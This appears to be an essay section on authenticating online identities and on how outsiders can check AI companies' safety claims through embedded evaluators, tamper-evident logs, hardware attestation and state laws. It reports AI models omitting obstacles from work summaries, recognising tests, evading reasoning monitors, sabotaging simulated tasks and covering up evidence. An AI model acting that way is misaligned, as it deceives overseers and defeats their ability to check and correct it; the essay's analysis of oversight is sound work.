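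Vouching costs no money. An established member vouches for a newcomer and loses standing if the newcomer cheats. Without this penalty, one fake account could vouch for the next. But the penalty makes members reluctant to vouch for people they don't know well, so a recent immigrant or someone from an isolated village might find nobody willing. The platform would also hold a list of who knows whom. If the police identified one member of a dissident group, they could use the list to find the others.

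The most ambitious remedy is a credential proving that an account belongs to one real person, without revealing who it is. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick proposed a version in which each person gets a free pseudonym that they can't replace. Such a credential can be built with a blind signature, which works like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. An applicant writes a random number on a slip and seals it in the envelope. An office checks her passport, confirms that she hasn't had a credential before, and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. She takes the slip out at home and uses it to open an account.

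The platform can see that the office signed the slip, but not who holds it. The office knows the clerk has a credential, but it never saw the number, so it can't tell which account is hers. If the platform bans her, she can't get another slip. As with Apple's reference images, other people get a reason for trust without learning her name.

This is much better for anonymous speakers than making everyone use a real name. Anarchaserver's *Who is harmed by a "Real Names" policy* lists the possible harms of such rules, from losing a job to arrest or execution in some countries. Anonymity may also improve the notes. Mohammadi and colleagues review research which found that contributors wrote more, and that their contributions became more neutral and of better quality, when the program stopped linking their notes to their public profiles.

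The protection is incomplete, though. If the clerk can have only one account, all her posts are linked, and one careless remark about her office could identify her as the person who filmed the mayor. With several accounts, she could have posted about her job and her politics separately.

People without documents, such as refugees who have lost their passports, can't prove to the office that they are new applicants. The office could scan their eyes or fingerprints, but this requires special equipment, and they can't change either if someone steals the data. A government that issues the credentials could also refuse them to its critics and create extra ones for its own agents.

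When users can't replace their identities, mistakes also become permanent. If a platform wrongly bans someone, or a thief misuses her account, she can't start again under a new pseudonym. Bans that expire after a few years would reduce this harm, but they would also let some cheaters return.

For Community Notes, I think the best compromise would be to require the credential only for ratings. Raters would have to show that they were separate people because they decide which notes appear. Anyone could still post, write a note or suggest a source without the credential, so the clerk could correct the caption on her first evening. People without documents would still have no say in which notes appear, and X would need to watch whether notes on subjects that matter to them became rarer.

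A credential doesn't show whether its owner is the one using it. Some people would sell theirs, and others would let an AI model choose their ratings. Credentials also wouldn't have stopped Shadow of Ezra's appeal on Telegram, because each subscriber who answered it could have been a real person with a valid credential and one vote.

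## Checking claims about AI systems: outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

People who doubt what an AI company says about its own model often have no evidence to examine, whereas anyone who doubts a Community Note can at least look at the post it corrects. The evidence about the model is inside the company and includes test results, transcripts of what the model did, computer logs, incident reports and employees' accounts.

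Outsiders can rarely reproduce this evidence. Many of the models are unreleased, and companies keep updating the others. If a company reports that its model sabotaged 3 of 1,000 simulated tasks, an outsider would need the same model version, tools and instructions to repeat the test. Even then, because a model's choices are partly random, another run of 1,000 tasks would show no sabotage about 5% of the time.

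The public therefore depends heavily on the companies for information about AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about the technology and its risks have come from the businesses that sell it.

### Three ways the evidence can mislead

Outsiders can forge a transcript of an AI model misbehaving, since a transcript is only text. A rival or a prankster can ask a chatbot for forty pages in which a company's model plots against its owners, complete with timestamps and file names. Forensic software has no pixels or sound to examine. Claude's text watermark might show that Claude chose the words, but not whether the user had asked for a story about a scheming AI.

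Developers can publish only the evidence that suits them. Suppose a flawed model has a 50% chance of passing each safety test, and its developer announces ten genuine passes. If the developer ran only ten tests, the model had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing them all. If the developer ran 20 and reported only passes, the model had a 59% chance of passing at least ten.

Models can also mislead their own developers. An AI agent that has worked on a task for hours usually ends with a summary, and few people read the full log to check it. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Someone who asks for a summary of 12 contracts may never learn that it covers only 11. OpenAI says extra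 instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to OpenAI safety documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. These findings are fairly credible because OpenAI had little reason to invent unflattering results about its own product.

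Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model recognizes the test. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test passes 95% of safe models but only 20% of dangerous ones. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If dangerous models recognize the test three-quarters of the time and always pass when they do, 80% of them pass, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

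Signatures can help against forgers, but they don't ensure that a developer publishes its failures or that a model reports a missing file. Somebody independent has to look inside the company to check for those problems.

### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. It has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, and one of these reviews shows what an outside reader can contribute.

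In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) thought the evidence for this was inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

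On October 15, Anthropic went much further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see the material and publish their conclusions.

A six-person team from METR, an outside evaluator, has Anthropic hardware, office space and nearly the same access to tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

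METR's most important report so far came from work that began before this announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews from August 12 to October 29. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, new models arrive sooner and people have less time to test them.

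Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

The main public evidence that progress has sped up is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but other defensible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave a figure of 1.4. A reader with only these figures can't rule out that progress has barely sped up.

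METR had more evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

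Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes his defense that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument, because anyone worried about AI progress has reason not to publish ways to speed it up. But it could justify withholding almost any detail about research speed, and outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic redacted too much.

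Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had proposed a stricter standard about six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to see enough evidence to make the scientific judgments themselves, because otherwise they can't tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. She also argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

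The November assessment falls short of Cotra's standard, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all. He also supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Legislators could then read the evidence without the company having to show it to competitors.

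### Two versions of the August risk report

METR did learn something from its access that outsiders could not have discovered. As Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

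According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that the figure was so close to 2, or that Anthropic was unsure which side of 2 it fell on.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations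 for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

### OpenAI's four agreements

After Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators this kind of access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to do the same. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Between them, the four will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems, each working within a scope agreed in advance.

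Apollo Research, which specializes in AI systems that deceive their developers, describes its pilot at OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will work inside the company for four months, which makes this the longer of the two pilots whose length is public. They will look for models that try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use. They will also check whether someone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt.

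In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes a plan to spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developer wanted). If those evaluations are poor, OpenAI's published alignment scores mean little, however honestly it reports them. Goodfire brings expertise in models' internal workings, which could help when a model's answers can't be trusted.

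METR now works with both companies, so it is well placed to compare them, but confidentiality limits the comparison. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names (METR, 2026), so a METR employee at OpenAI may not know what a colleague has seen at Anthropic.

The four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this.

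A narrow scope gives the evaluators a definite question to answer and exposes fewer of the company's secrets. But if Transluce's team noticed something odd in how OpenAI monitors its agents, the team might have no right to investigate further. Apollo partly protects itself against this by keeping the right to explain its conditions publicly, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

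### What access can settle

Evaluators used to receive a model shortly before its release and test that version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because companies use models internally long before releasing them. It cites this year's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

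An embedded evaluator can also choose what to examine. Suppose an agent misreports its work in 1% of its sessions. An evaluator who draws 300 sessions at random and reads them carefully has a 95% chance of finding at least one misleading report. If the company picks the 300 sessions, finding no misleading reports proves very little. The evaluator can therefore read just a sample, as long as they know it was drawn from the complete set of sessions.

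Access lets outsiders test a company's safeguards as well as read about them. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting the live system, but METR hasn't verified this, so readers again have to rely on the company's word.

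Evaluators still get most of their information through the company. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. In the recent assessment, METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It could examine the models' scores but didn't run its own tests.

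Honest reports can also be wrong. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model sped up their own work by a factor of about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for the same slow training run, and METR estimated that the models sped up overall progress by only about a factor of two.

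### Pressure on evaluators and employees

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies or gifts from employees of the leading ones. It acknowledges using large amounts of free computing credit from these companies. This ties METR to them much less than a fee would, especially since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Some other evaluators have closer business ties. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet it has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. The partnership gives readers more reason to ask for the evidence behind Accenture's assessments, though it doesn't show that the assessments will be lenient.

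Even an unpaid evaluator depends on the company for access. METR admits that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research, before METR had reached any conclusion. Unlike bank examiners, who can demand a bank's records, METR can only report that it didn't see the information.

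People also move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. OpenAI's rules for its four evaluators also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

Employees have the most to lose. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

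The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without the messages and the policies. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs rules about who can send what, and someone can break them with good intentions. But even if OpenAI followed its policies exactly, employees who don't know the details may decide that talking to an evaluator is risky. The company's agreements with the four evaluators include terms for discussions with employees. How useful those discussions are will depend on whether employees believe they can speak freely.

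### Denying a genuine leak

An employee who gives up on official channels might send a reporter a log in which her company's model hides a failed test. Ten years ago, a knowledgeable forger would have needed days to write something equally detailed. Now the company can dismiss the log as AI-generated even if it is real, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

It could make this denial without examining the file, and she would have trouble answering it because showing how she got the log could reveal who she is. If she had used Claude to tidy her covering note, Claude's watermark would make the denial more convincing.

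Email is sometimes easier to authenticate than a chat log copied into a text file, which has no cryptographic signature. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages to prevent spam, and the signature remains valid if somebody leaks the message. In 2016, people used such signatures to check emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

The reporter could look for a second employee who knows about the failed test, or for a detail that only later becomes public. An embedded evaluator might find the original log within minutes. But the evaluator has probably promised not to discuss confidential records, and confirming a leak would break that promise. I think future agreements should let evaluators state publicly when a company has falsely denied that a safety record is genuine, without revealing anything else in the record.

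### Logs, attestation and proofs

Some of these disputes would be easier to settle if companies kept records that they could not quietly change. In an append-only log, each new record gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

hash of record k = H(hash of record k − 1, record k)

H is the fixed formula that computes the hash. If the company alters or deletes record 5, the hash of every record after it changes. The company signs the latest hash each day and gives it to an outsider, such as an evaluator or a regulator, who can then detect any rewriting of the earlier records.

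Arranging the hashes in a tree makes it quick to check a single record. In a log of a billion records, about 30 hashes are enough to show that a particular record is included. The employee in the example could attach those hashes to her leak, and the reporter could use them to check the leaked record against the hash the company had already signed. The company could no longer plausibly claim that a chatbot had made up the record, although its logs of who had requested those hashes might identify her.

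Public append-only logs are a mature technology. Web browsers have relied on logs of website certificates for years, and Apple uses one for the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers. But a log shows only that a record existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since. The record could have been false from the start, or the company could have left an incident out of the log.

An AI agent could also tamper with the records of its own work before they reach the log. METR warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. The software that writes the log therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't access.

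Hardware attestation can help evaluators check whether the model they tested is the one the company uses. When a server starts, a protected part of its chip computes a hash of the software, which can include the model's weights, and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer installed. Evaluators can compare this hash with that of the tested model.

If they match, that server loaded that model. The company could still run another model on other servers, and attestation can't show that the tested model is safe. Nvidia has sold AI chips with an attestation feature since 2023, but it isn't yet a reliable defense against a dishonest owner. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel server with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which an AI company has.

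Cryptographic proofs of computation don't require anyone to trust the chip. The company first publishes a hash-like commitment to its model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, the company computes a short proof that the committed model produces that answer from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

These proofs are still too slow for everyday use. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the leading models are far larger. Spot checks would be more practical. Proving 300 randomly chosen runs at 15 minutes each would take 75 hours of computing and have a 95% chance of exposing a company that had substituted another model in 1% of its runs. The company would have to commit to all its answers before learning which ones the evaluator had chosen.

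Even a perfect proof shows only which model computed an answer. If GPT-6.2 Astra writes a summary that fails to mention a missing file, the proof will confirm that the model wrote the summary but won't reveal the omission.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts as such an incident if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent's failure to report a missing file would not normally qualify.

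The public won't see the reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary. A company that concealed an incident would be breaking the law, but someone would have to discover the incident before the law could be enforced.

SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes such discoveries more likely. The protection covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company. It doesn't mention private evaluators, so a researcher who took the same concern to METR might not be protected.

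New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline gives developers less time to prepare a flattering account, but their first reports may also contain more mistakes.

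Both states rely on companies to report on themselves. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company will find it harder to refuse an auditor required by law than an evaluator it invited, although it may still pay the auditor.

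The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire one by December 31. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before those standards are set.
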